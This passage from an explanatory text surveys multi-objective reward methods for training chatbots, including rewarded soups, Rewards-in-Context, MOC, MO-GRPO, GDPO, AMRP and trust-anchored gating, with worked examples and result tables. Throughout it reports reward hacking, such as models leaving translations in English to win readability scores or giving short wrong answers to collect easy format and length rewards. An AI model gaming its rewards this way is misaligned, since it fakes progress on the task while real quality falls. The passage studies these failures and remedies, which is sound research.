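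The study doesn't establish that helpfulness and harmlessness inevitably conflict, because its results may also reflect small models and one-sided data. The mixed models were less accurate on their own validation data than the specialised ones, but in one family of models the gap shrank from about 6 points at 135 million parameters to 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. Bai and colleagues had found a similar effect of size. The harmlessness data also came from workers who had chosen the more harmful reply, the method that Bai and colleagues blamed for their bots' crude refusals.

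Helpfulness and harmlessness would sometimes conflict even with a perfect reward model. If someone asks for working instructions for a weapon, no reply can both provide them and be safe, so developers have to decide which quality takes priority. The bot that recommended therapy to every unhappy user could have given a sympathetic and useful reply that was just as safe, so no trade-off was necessary in that case.

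## Setting the balance after training

Developers must choose fixed weights and fixed safety limits before they can see how the finished chatbot behaves. The choice also applies to every user, although some people enjoy a chatbot that jokes and others only want the answer. Several methods instead produce a range of policies, or one adjustable policy, so that someone can set the balance after training.

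### One policy for each weighting

The most direct method is to pick a set of weightings, train a separate policy on each weighted sum of the rewards, and compare the policies. With weights in steps of 0.1, two rewards need 11 policies, three need 66 and five need 1,001. A coarser grid requires less training, but Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that small changes in the weights can lead to very different policies. The method assumes that some weighting on the grid comes close to what the user wants.

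Each policy is trained for its own balance of qualities. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) explain in *Which Preferences to Train On?* why the best policy for a weighted sum lies on the Pareto front if every weight is above zero. If another policy were better on one quality and no worse on the rest, it would have a higher sum. If a quality has a weight of zero, the best policy may not lie on the front, because it can lose some of that quality, gain nothing on the others, and still have the highest sum.

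### Averaging the trained models

A rewarded soup needs only one training run per reward. All the runs start from the same model, and each produces a specialist. To get a particular balance, a program averages the specialists' parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2 + \dots + \lambda_K\theta_K$$

The shares λ add up to 1. If a parameter is 0.2 in the humour specialist and 0.6 in the helpfulness specialist, it becomes 0.3 in a soup that is three-quarters humour. The soup is a single network the same size as one specialist, so it takes no more compute to run. To choose the shares, someone tries several soups on sample prompts.

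It isn't obvious that this should work, and for networks trained separately from scratch it generally doesn't. Specialists that start from the same model stay fairly close together, however. Rame and colleagues state what they need as a working hypothesis. For each reward R_k,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is the average reward from picking a specialist at random for each reply, with probabilities λ. The hypothesis is therefore that a soup does at least as well on every reward as this random choice. A second, stronger hypothesis is that the soups together cover the Pareto front. The researchers prove approximate versions of both for a simplified case with quadratic rewards, but support for the method comes mainly from experiments.

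In summarisation tests with LLaMA-7B, where one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy, the soups did about as well as separate policies. The researchers also averaged four specialist models for a chat assistant, but all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed only in how their developers had built them. This made it a weak test of qualities that conflict.

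### Writing the balance into the prompt

The restaurant agent of 2017 already took its weights as an input. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, do something similar with a large language model, but they write target scores into the prompt and use no reinforcement learning:

1. Reward models score the replies in an existing dataset, and a program adds each reply's scores to its prompt. The model learns to reproduce the reply from the prompt and the scores, so even a bad reply is useful as an example of what low scores mean.
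2. Few replies in the data score highly on several qualities at once. The model therefore writes 20,000 new ones to prompts that ask for high scores, and the reward models grade them. A filter removes those that fall below a threshold on *every* quality, and the model trains on the rest, together with original replies that pass the same filter.
3. When a user supplies weights, a program converts them into target scores.

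For K qualities, any quality with a weight of at least 1/K gets the top of its score range as its target. A quality with a smaller weight w gets a target that is a fraction Kw of the way from the bottom of its range to the top. The standardised scores run from about −4 to 4, so weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become targets of 4, 0.8 and 0.8. Equal weights give all three qualities a target of 4, a combination that the training data are very unlikely to contain. The method therefore assumes that the model can extrapolate from the scores in its training data, and that the developer knows a sensible range for each reward.

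Yang and colleagues measured the cost for two rewards and five weightings:

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 5 | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, existing data only | 1 | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two rounds of new replies | 1 | 153.2 |

Each reinforcement-learning run took about 300 hours, so a third reward would add about 300 hours of training for the soups but very little for Rewards-in-Context.

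*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a single model, but with reinforcement learning. Its method, multi-objective control or MOC, writes the weights themselves into the prompt. PPO then balances two aims: a high weighted sum of rewards, and average scores close to the requested weights. The second aim is odd because the paper rescales rewards so that an average score counts as 1 and a score two standard deviations below average counts as 0. If a user asks for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, this aim alone would push both scores to one standard deviation below average. It still seems to help, since removing it in a test with Qwen2.5-7B made the model follow the requested balance less reliably and also worsened the front. The method takes about as much compute as training on one reward, and a single graphics card was enough for a 7-billion-parameter model.

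One model can handle all balances between rewards only if it has been trained on them, and Lee and colleagues found that the right mix of balances for training depends on the rewards. Training mostly on even balances worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the Pareto front collapsed for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting training towards the balances that the current model handles worst. They report that it produced the best front on most tasks after 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the compute used for separate policies in their set-up.

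### Hypervolume

A set of policies gives a set of points, which are awkward to compare, so researchers usually summarise them by *hypervolume*. They choose a reference point that is worse than every policy on every quality. For two qualities, they draw a rectangle from the reference point to each policy's point. The hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. For three qualities, the rectangles become boxes.

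The help-desk bots A, B and C had scores of (0.90, 0.20), (0.80, 0.60) and (0.50, 0.85). With a reference point of (0, 0), the area is

$$0.50 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.625$$

A single bot at (0.80, 0.80) would have a hypervolume of 0.64, slightly more than the three together, although it offers no choice of balance. If the reference point moves to (−1, −1), the three bots have the larger hypervolume, 3.375 to 3.24. The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of reference point. Hypervolume also doesn't show whether a user who asks for more humour gets it, or whether the scores are meaningful.

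Some papers instead measure the area that a front fails to reach, so lower is better. On this measure, Rame and colleagues found that soups did worse than separate policies on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) but better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

### The test with harmlessness, helpfulness and humour

Researchers have tested many of these methods in much the same way. A chatbot answers prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and three openly available reward models score its replies for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour.

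Yang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and 2,000 test prompts. A policy trained on only one of the three rewards did well on that reward and worse on the other two. At equal weights, the methods that used all three rewards gave more balanced results, and Rewards-in-Context was the most balanced. Across 13 weightings, it also had a better front than rewarded soups. Because of the cost, the researchers trained a separate policy only for equal weights, so the test can't compare the whole front of that method with the others.

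He and colleagues report these hypervolumes, where higher is better:

| Rewards | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | Separate policies | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | 14.176 | 6.692 | 6.769 | 6.100 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.220 | 9.257 | 9.047 | 8.905 |
| All three | 50.331 | 27.629 | – | – |

MOC has the largest hypervolume in every comparison, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret. The separate policies covered only five weightings while the other methods covered 11, and adding points can never reduce a hypervolume. Hypervolume also exaggerates differences more as the number of rewards grows. In the three-reward test, MOC's hypervolume was 1.82 times as large, but a box grows by the same factor when each side is made only 22% longer.

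A further test used random weightings that were not in MOC's training set and a reference point of (−3, −3). MOC's lead over Rewards-in-Context shrank from 112% to between 2% and 21% on humour and helpfulness, but grew from 10% to between 35% and 60% on harmlessness and helpfulness. He and colleagues caution against comparing the raw volumes from the two tests, because the random weightings don't span the whole front. MOC was ahead in both tests, but its lead varied so much that no single percentage seems to describe it.

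The shared model's clear advantage over policies trained for a single weighting is also surprising. A dedicated policy should be hard to beat at its own weighting, so the baseline runs may have stopped well short of the best achievable results. New methods tend to outperform others in the papers that introduce them. *UC-MOA* (2025) also reports the outermost front on similar tasks, ahead of Rewards-in-Context.

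Control was much less precise with three rewards than with two. MOC's scores followed the order of the requested weights perfectly with two rewards, but with three, the rank correlation between weight and score was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness, so asking for more helpfulness didn't always produce more of it. Rewards-in-Context had an average correlation of 0.33 across the three rewards.

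### Replies that no weighting selects

Weighted sums of rewards tend to favour extremes. He and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game in which an agent spends 200 steps fishing or gathering wood, each of which succeeds half the time. However the agent divides its time, it collects about 100 items. If wood has a weight of 0.6 and fish 0.4, gathering only wood earns about 60 points, while an even split earns about 50. In their experiment, agents trained on a weighted sum often ended up near one extreme, while MOC kept close to the requested proportions.

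A compromise does even worse when it gives up more than it gains. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove a coffee stain, and there are three possible replies:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 1 | 0 |
| A joke with no advice | 0 | 1 |
| Brief advice with a mild joke | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If helpfulness has weight w and humour has weight 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two is always at least 0.5, so the third is never the highest, whatever the weights. He and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of weighted sums, which often miss the parts of a Pareto front that bend inwards.

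But a chatbot can also choose at random. If it tosses a coin to choose between the instructions and the joke, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), better than the third reply on both qualities. The tests above plot averages, so they would rate the coin toss above the third reply, even though it never produces a reply that is both helpful and funny. MOC's second aim doesn't prevent this, because it is also defined by average scores.

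The effect on a conversation depends on how the qualities add up across turns. In a long chat, solid advice at one turn and a good joke at the next may be better than a mediocre mixture every time. But someone who asks a single question about a stain gets either dry instructions or a joke that doesn't help. For harmlessness, the average is a poor guide in a conversation of any length, because a safe reply doesn't undo a dangerous one.

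The reward can favour replies that have both qualities by multiplying the scores within each reply, as OpenAI's safe-completion training does. The third reply then gets a reward of about 0.20 and the others get 0. The coin toss also gets 0, because the multiplication comes before the averaging.

### Choosing among hacked policies

A setting for the balance doesn't correct the scores being balanced. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models both add an undeserved bonus b for long replies, so that r₁ = q₁ + b and r₂ = q₂ + b, where q₁ and q₂ are the true qualities. The weighted sum is

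$$w r_1 + (1-w) r_2 = w q_1 + (1-w) q_2 + b$$

The bonus is the same at every weighting, so every policy on the front has the same incentive to pad its replies. If only the helpfulness model has this flaw, the bonus shrinks to wb, and a user can reduce it further only by asking for less helpfulness.

Rame and colleagues suggest that soups could soften the effect of some badly designed rewards, but their formal result assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of the training rewards, so it doesn't cover errors like the length bonus. They acknowledge that policies may hack those rewards. Avoiding reinforcement learning, as Rewards-in-Context does, doesn't remove the problem. That method learns what high-scoring replies look like, including any that score highly by mistake, and its second stage then selects more of them.

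Most of the evidence for these methods can't detect hacking, because the same reward models train the chatbot and judge the result. This applies to the tests by Yang and colleagues and to *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which reports a better front than separate policies or soups. The evaluation by He and colleagues also relies on reward models, but they say that human evaluation would be stronger evidence, and one of their samples shows why. When a user asks how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping, the chatbot, with all the weight on helpfulness, starts by suggesting a slow and careful approach.

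*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) used synthetic data for which the true Pareto front was known, and found that existing methods consistently failed to reach it. Such a test measures how well a method optimises its rewards, but doesn't check whether those rewards are right.

Rame and colleagues did use measures that were not part of training, but for image captions. They trained one specialist on BLEU1, a formula that counts matching words, and another on ROUGE, which measures how much of a human caption the system reproduces. The soups scored better than either specialist on other formulas. This is some evidence that averaging can help beyond the rewards used in training. But all these formulas compare a caption with the same human examples, so they may share weaknesses. Captions are also far simpler than conversations.

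Postponing the choice does make one safeguard easier. A developer can ask people to rate replies from 11 soups and pick the best soup, without training anything new. The ratings are a held-out measure, so they can help the developer avoid the soups that hack the reward most, but they can't help if every soup has learned the same hack.

The developer also has to decide who controls the setting. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could ask for harmful target scores, such as the lowest possible harmlessness. They recommend extra checks and filters.

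## Why a sum of valid rewards can favour the wrong behaviour

Developers use weights to balance the qualities they reward, but two components with equal weights often influence training unequally. This happens when their scores vary by different amounts or when one is much easier to earn. Training can then improve other qualities while worsening the one that matters most, even when every component measures what it should.

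### Scores that vary more count for more

Suppose one reward model scores a chatbot's help-desk replies for accuracy, and most of its scores lie within one point of their average. Another scores the same replies for politeness, and most of its scores lie within five points of their average. If a company adds the two scores, politeness accounts for most of the differences between totals, and GRPO trains the chatbot using only those differences.

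Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely a reply's advantage follows each component. If the components are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation for component i is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}}$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of its scores. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 for accuracy and 0.98 for politeness.

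Their method, MO-GRPO, computes a separate advantage for each component and then adds the advantages:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ij} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_i)}$$

Here r_ij is reply j's score on component i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Both correlations in the example become 0.71. Multiplying all the politeness scores by ten would now have no effect, which is useful because reward model scores have no natural unit.

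In a test of this, a model had to translate English text into readable Japanese or Chinese. One reward measured accuracy by comparing the translation with a reference, and the other measured readability. Trained with ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to leave the text in English, which earned high readability scores. One English output that should have been in Japanese scored 0.99 for readability.

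The table gives the Chinese results. "Without division" means GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the translations with those of the untrained model. The last two columns show results with a large added penalty for text in the wrong language.

| Method | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
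|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO without division | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO clearly helped, but the readability score was faulty, so this was also ordinary reward hacking. After the researchers repaired the score, plain GRPO did almost as well. Normalising the rewards had given accuracy more influence, which reduced the gain from exploiting the fault.

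In the Japanese task, Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed means and standard deviations estimated before training. This prevented the hacking too, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group. They acknowledge that equal influence is a poor choice when one quality matters more than another, as safety matters more than style. A developer could weight the normalised components, but they didn't test this.

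### Different totals with the same advantages

GRPO can also lose information when all the components use the same scale. Suppose two prompts have two replies each, and each reply is scored 0 or 1 on two components. For the first prompt, one reply earns neither component and the other earns one, so the totals are (0, 1). For the second prompt, one reply earns neither and the other earns both, so the totals are (0, 2). The means are 0.5 and 1, and the standard deviations are also 0.5 and 1. Both groups therefore get advantages of (−1, +1), and the reply that earned both components gets no more credit than the one that earned only one.

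*GDPO* (2026), like MO-GRPO, first normalises each component within the group and then adds the results. A component on which all replies score the same contributes 0, so the groups now get (−1, +1) and (−2, +2). GDPO then normalises these sums over the whole training batch to stop the advantages from growing as developers add components. If the batch contains only these four replies, the results are (−0.63, +0.63) and (−1.26, +1.26), and the reply with both components still gets twice the credit.

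The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which now covers GDPO, calls this loss of information in GRPO *reward collapse*. *GDPO* reports that its method converged better than GRPO on both format and correctness in a test where a model had to call software tools in a set format.

However, separate normalisation doesn't always prevent profile aliasing. In the help-desk group from the introduction with one reply of each type, half the replies earned the accuracy reward and half earned the questioning reward. A reply with only good advice therefore gets +1 for accuracy and −1 for questioning, and a reply with only a good question gets −1 for accuracy and +1 for questioning. The two scores sum to 0 in each case, so both replies still have an advantage of 0.

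The harder help-desk case shows what normalising can and can't do:

| Reply | Accuracy | Questioning | Advantage from the total | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better advice, no question | 0.7 | 0 | −0.70 | +0.15 |
| Weaker advice, no question | 0.6 | 0 | −1.26 | −0.16 |
| Good question, no advice (two replies) | 0 | 1 | +0.98 | +0.01 |

Normalising removes the strong push towards questions, but a question with no advice still ranks above the weaker advice. The two components now have similar influence, whereas the company wanted accuracy to come first.

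### Easy rewards crowd out hard ones

Some qualities are much easier to learn than others. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for giving a correct answer, putting the reasoning and answer inside the required tags, and staying within a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

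A correct, tidy and short reply would have earned 3, so the sum did rank the best reply highest. But the model can't produce such replies at will. Suppose a careful attempt at a hard problem is correct 40% of the time, and half of such attempts run out of room and lose both the format and length rewards. A careful attempt then has an expected total of 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.4. A quick guess in the right format earns 2 even when it is wrong.

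Once guesses dominate, the model may be unable to recover. If all eight replies to a problem are wrong, their accuracy scores are identical and don't affect the advantages. Yuan and colleagues call this *shortcut lock-in*.

An experiment in *Multi-Reward Hacking* gives some independent evidence for this. The researchers rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for short ones. They used a Lagrange multiplier to require that at least half the answers be short. When the model exceeded that target, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The model still ended up giving nine-token answers, most of them wrong.

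### Moving weight to the neglected reward

A possible remedy is to change the weights during training. DRBO, a 2025 method by Chen and others, has two versions. One gives more weight to components with low scores, and the other to those that have recently improved most.

The method from Yuan and colleagues, adaptive multi-reward projection or AMRP, combines three signals for each component i:

$$S_i = \ln\big(1 + e^{k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\big) \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i} \qquad P_i = \ln\big(1 + e^{-k_p\Delta_i}\big)$$

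- *Shortfall*, S, is high when the component's running average μ_i is below the mean of all the components' averages.
- *Volatility*, V, is high when scores vary a lot relative to their average. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to μ_i to avoid dividing by zero.)
- *Progress*, P, is high when the average has stopped rising or has fallen. Δ_i is its change since the last step.

The constants k_s, k_p and λ set the strength of each signal. The program multiplies the three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1:

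$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

Suppose every score is 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and none of these averages is changing. With the settings used for mathematics (5, 5 and 1), the weights are about 2.60 for accuracy and 0.20 each for format and length. A wrong reply with the right format and length then receives a total reward of about 0.40, while a correct reply that fails on both receives about 2.60.

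For scores of 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on the average, so the volatility signal mainly gives extra weight to rewards that replies seldom earn. The shortfall signal already tends to do this. The progress signal is usually weak. If a running average rises by 0.02 in one step, which is fast for a smoothed average, P falls by only about 7%.

The table gives average scores on three sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba.

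| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, more weight on low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, more weight on rising scores | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with equal weights made the model much worse at mathematics, and AMRP was the only method in the table that made it better. But the last column is the equally weighted sum divided by three, and AMRP has the lowest average of the trained models. Training with equal weights therefore worked as intended. AMRP is better only if accuracy matters more than format and length. In mathematics it surely does, but a developer who thinks so could also have given accuracy a larger fixed weight.

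Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which raised accuracy only to 45.92. But these weights favour accuracy far less than 2.60, 0.20 and 0.20 do. The published comparison includes neither a stronger fixed weighting nor a model trained on accuracy alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting the weights and how much from favouring accuracy. With a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP raised accuracy from 15.87 to 18.60 and the average from 70.49 to 70.97, compared with equal weights.

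Removing the progress signal lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 60.72 to 57.12, a surprisingly large drop given how little the signal changes the weights. Accuracy under other settings ranged from 54.45 to 60.72, and the default settings gave the highest. Each result came from a single training run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Answering questions from retrieved documents is closer to what a chatbot does. In this task, the model was rewarded for correctness and for citations that support the answer. In one example, the answer in the documents was Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of a government department and never mentioned him. Compared with equal weights, AMRP raised Qwen3-4B's correctness from 38.38 to 43.70 and its citation score from 63.69 to 74.56. Both scores also rose for Llama 3.1 8B, so equal weights had left both models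 below the Pareto front. But the same automatic measures were used for training and testing, so these results don't rule out hacking.

### A proof with two behaviours

The failures so far could be accidents of training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* proves that one kind is not, using a model with a single prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for correctness and the secondary one for brevity. Besides doing nothing useful, the policy can choose between two behaviours:

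- The easy behaviour always earns the secondary reward. With probability η, it earns the primary reward too.
- The hard behaviour earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

In the paper, η is the *compatibility* of the rewards and ρ is the *primary success rate*. If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the hard behaviour earns both rewards 10% of the time, the primary reward alone 81% of the time and nothing 9% of the time.

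| | Easy behaviour | Hard behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the primary reward | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Chance of the secondary reward | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Expected sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Expected true reward, weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.829 |

The easy behaviour has a higher expected sum of rewards, although the hard one is over four times as good by the true reward. The gap of 0.09 between the expected sums equals the probability that the hard behaviour earns nothing, so the easy behaviour has the higher expected sum whenever the hard one has any chance of failing, however small.

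The theorem covers any aggregation that treats the two rewards interchangeably, scores one success higher than none, and never scores two successes lower than one. If η and ρ are both below 1, average GRPO updates drive the probability of the easy behaviour to 1 from any starting policy.

The proof pairs the outcomes of the two behaviours. When both rewards come by luck, the behaviours earn the same. Otherwise the easy behaviour earns exactly one reward and the hard behaviour earns one or none, so the easy behaviour never earns less in any pair. A reply's advantage can't fall when its total rises, so the easy behaviour has the higher average advantage at every stage of training.

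The easy behaviour can still lose ground for a while, because the update also depends on how often the policy produces each behaviour. In one calculation with η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the policy starts with the hard behaviour 45% of the time, the easy one 5% and neither the remaining 50%. At first the hard behaviour becomes more common and the true reward rises, so a developer who checked only early in training would see real improvement. The easy behaviour then takes over, reaching 99% after 10,235 updates.

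Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the designers want. If they valued both rewards equally, the easy behaviour would be the right choice. The model leaves out a behaviour that always earns both rewards, because η is fixed and the same for both behaviours. Such a behaviour would have a sum of 2 and beat the other two. Real chatbots can sometimes learn to be both brief and correct, so the theorem describes what happens when earning both rewards is a matter of luck.

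### Why a smaller weight may not be enough

The obvious fix is to give the secondary reward less weight. In the two-behaviour model, the hard behaviour has the higher expected total if the ratio of secondary to primary weight is less than ρ, the primary success rate. With a primary weight of 0.9 and a secondary weight of 0.1, the ratio is 0.11, so the hard behaviour has the higher expected total for any prompt with a primary success rate above 0.11.

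Under GRPO, a small weight on brevity doesn't limit its influence when correctness doesn't distinguish between the replies to a prompt. Suppose eight replies to a difficult problem are all wrong, but two are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short replies score 0.1 and the rest score 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the short replies an advantage of +1.73. They would get the same advantage if the weight were 0.001, because the division cancels the weight.

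*Multi-Reward Hacking* trained models on mathematics problems with a primary reward for correct answers. One secondary reward was for answers under 200 tokens, which a developer might reasonably want. Another was deliberately flawed because it favoured negative final answers, when only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the flawed reward, Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of the problems within four attempts, nearly as many as when trained on correctness alone (63.4%). The smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved 4.0% and answered almost every problem with a negative number. On that model, every weight tested for the flawed reward between 0.1 and 0.5 eventually led to the same collapse.

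A KL penalty also failed to solve the problem. With equal weights on correctness and brevity, a small penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a large one almost stopped the model from learning.

A small weight might work better without GRPO's division. In the model, the threshold then depends only on ρ, although very hard prompts still need a very small weight. The experiments tested GRPO without division only with equal weights, and it also collapsed there.

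### Credit for the secondary reward only after the primary one

The remedy in *Multi-Reward Hacking* is *trust-anchored gating*, or TAG. For two rewards, the formula is

$$R = r_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda r_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

where r_P is the primary reward, r_A is the secondary one and λ sets how much the secondary one matters. With λ at 1, a reply earns 1 for both, 0.5 for the primary reward alone and 0 otherwise, even if it earns the secondary reward. In the example above, the expected reward is 0.10 for the easy behaviour and 0.505 for the hard one. A second theorem shows that GRPO then converges to the hard behaviour from any starting policy, for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above zero and η is below 1.

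This closely resembles the gate that Ultes and Maier applied to spoken dialogue, which rewarded a conversation for being pleasant only if it succeeded. Unlike multiplying the two rewards, it still gives some reward to a correct but long answer. Multiplying them would give both behaviours the same expected reward of 0.10.

TAG requires one reward to be designated as primary. A developer could choose it, but the researchers propose an automatic procedure. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved, using the KL divergence per token. The reward that moved its copy least becomes the primary one. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the model towards replies it would almost never have written before training, such as a bare guess. In every test, the copy trained on the secondary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far,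 so the procedure always chose correctness.

However, small movement is an unreliable sign that a reward is important. Suppose every reply already earns full marks for politeness. Training a copy of the model on politeness alone would give GRPO no signal, so the copy wouldn't move and the test would make politeness the primary reward. The researchers acknowledge that low movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. Chatbot developers usually know which quality matters most, so it seems safer to let them choose the primary reward.

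The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B with rewards for correctness and brevity. The model solved few problems before training, probably because the 512-token limit cut many of its answers short.

| Training reward | Solved within four attempts | Average tokens | Replies both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
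| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

TAG cut the average length by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but solved about five percentage points fewer problems. In programming tests with rewards for correct and fast code, it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 59.3% for correctness alone and 35.0% for the equal sum. Its programs were also somewhat faster than those produced by training on correctness alone.

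TAG did not stop the model from giving short wrong answers. With Qwen3-1.7B, about 39% of replies after training were short and wrong, although such replies had earned no reward. The model had probably learned to be brief on problems it could solve, then did the same on problems it couldn't.

TAG's advantage was also smaller with Llama models. When the researchers rewarded brevity, its accuracy was 65.7% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.7% on the 8-billion-parameter one, well below the 76.6% that both reached when trained on correctness alone. The method with a Lagrange multiplier also stayed above 60% on both. The very large gaps on these models came from the reward for negative answers, which is useful only as a test.

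### Does normalising each reward help?

*Multi-Reward Hacking* found that MO-GRPO collapsed much like a plain sum, whereas Ichihara and colleagues found that it prevented hacking. These results are compatible because the imbalance between rewards had a different cause in each study. In Ichihara and colleagues' translation tests, one reward varied more than the other, and normalising corrected that. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, correctness and brevity were both scored 0 or 1, but brevity was easier to earn, so normalising them did not prevent the collapse.

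Normalising each reward separately can even make the second problem worse. Suppose that six of eight replies are correct but long, one is short but wrong, and one is neither correct nor short. Under a plain sum, the first seven replies all have a total of 1 and an advantage of +0.38. With separate normalisation, the short wrong reply gets +2.65 for brevity, because it is the only short one, and −1.73 for being wrong, for a total of +0.91. That is more than four times the +0.20 that each correct reply gets.

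The main theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but the paper's calculations suggest that with groups of eight and a primary success rate of 0.9, MO-GRPO moves to the easy behaviour if compatibility is below about 0.18. Above that, the outcome depends on the starting policy. At a compatibility of 0.2, for example, MO-GRPO kept the hard behaviour from a starting point where the plain sum lost it. In tool calling, the rewards for correctness and format are highly compatible because a correct call usually has to be in the right format. This may help explain GDPO's gains there.

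*Multi-Reward Hacking* didn't test GDPO, but GDPO normalises within each group in the same way as MO-GRPO. GDPO also rescales the advantages over the whole batch, but this doesn't change their order, so it wouldn't remove the extra credit for a rare shortcut.

Yuan and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics with equal weights. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 52.54, above the 37.53 it reached with GRPO but below the 55.92 it had before training. PPO, which doesn't normalise the components separately, reached 54.34 with equal weights. AMRP raised accuracy with all three methods, but the result was higher with GRPO (60.72) than with GDPO (57.24). Separate normalisation therefore seems worth using when rewards have different scales, but it can't replace a decision about which reward matters most.

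### What carries over to chatbots

Most of these experiments used mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer and correctness is obviously the main goal. Rewards also interfere with each other in the training of spoken assistants, but there is less evidence that these remedies improve ordinary conversation.

Yuan and colleagues tested AMRP on open-ended prompts with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training with equal weights raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 57.91 to 78.92, and AMRP raised it to 79.50. The three scores tended to rise together, which left little imbalance to correct. The same reward model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so users may not notice even AMRP's small gain.

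Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on general instructions, using a reward model that favours long answers and a second reward for staying close to a reference length. With Qwen, ordinary GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it had started. The researchers regard staying near the starting model as the best outcome when two important rewards conflict. Without human ratings or an independent judge, we can't tell whether either method improved the answers.

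TAG's rule could suit a conflict between safety and helpfulness, although nobody in these studies tested it there. In the earlier example about car thieves, making safety the primary reward with λ at 1 would give the refusal 0.55, the instructions about 0.10 and the outline 0.72. A safe but completely unhelpful refusal would still score 0.5, whereas multiplying the two scores, as OpenAI does, can push it down to the level of a severe violation. However, the theorem covers only rewards of 0 or 1, not graded scores like these.

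The help-desk bot is a harder case because it sometimes has to ask a question before it can give good advice. If accurate advice is the primary reward, TAG gives a good question with no advice the same reward as a useless reply. This prevents the bot from earning reward with questions alone, but it also fails to encourage the questions it needs to ask. The accuracy score would have to cover the whole conversation, so that a question could earn credit for the advice it later made possible.

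## Dialogue agents graded by language models

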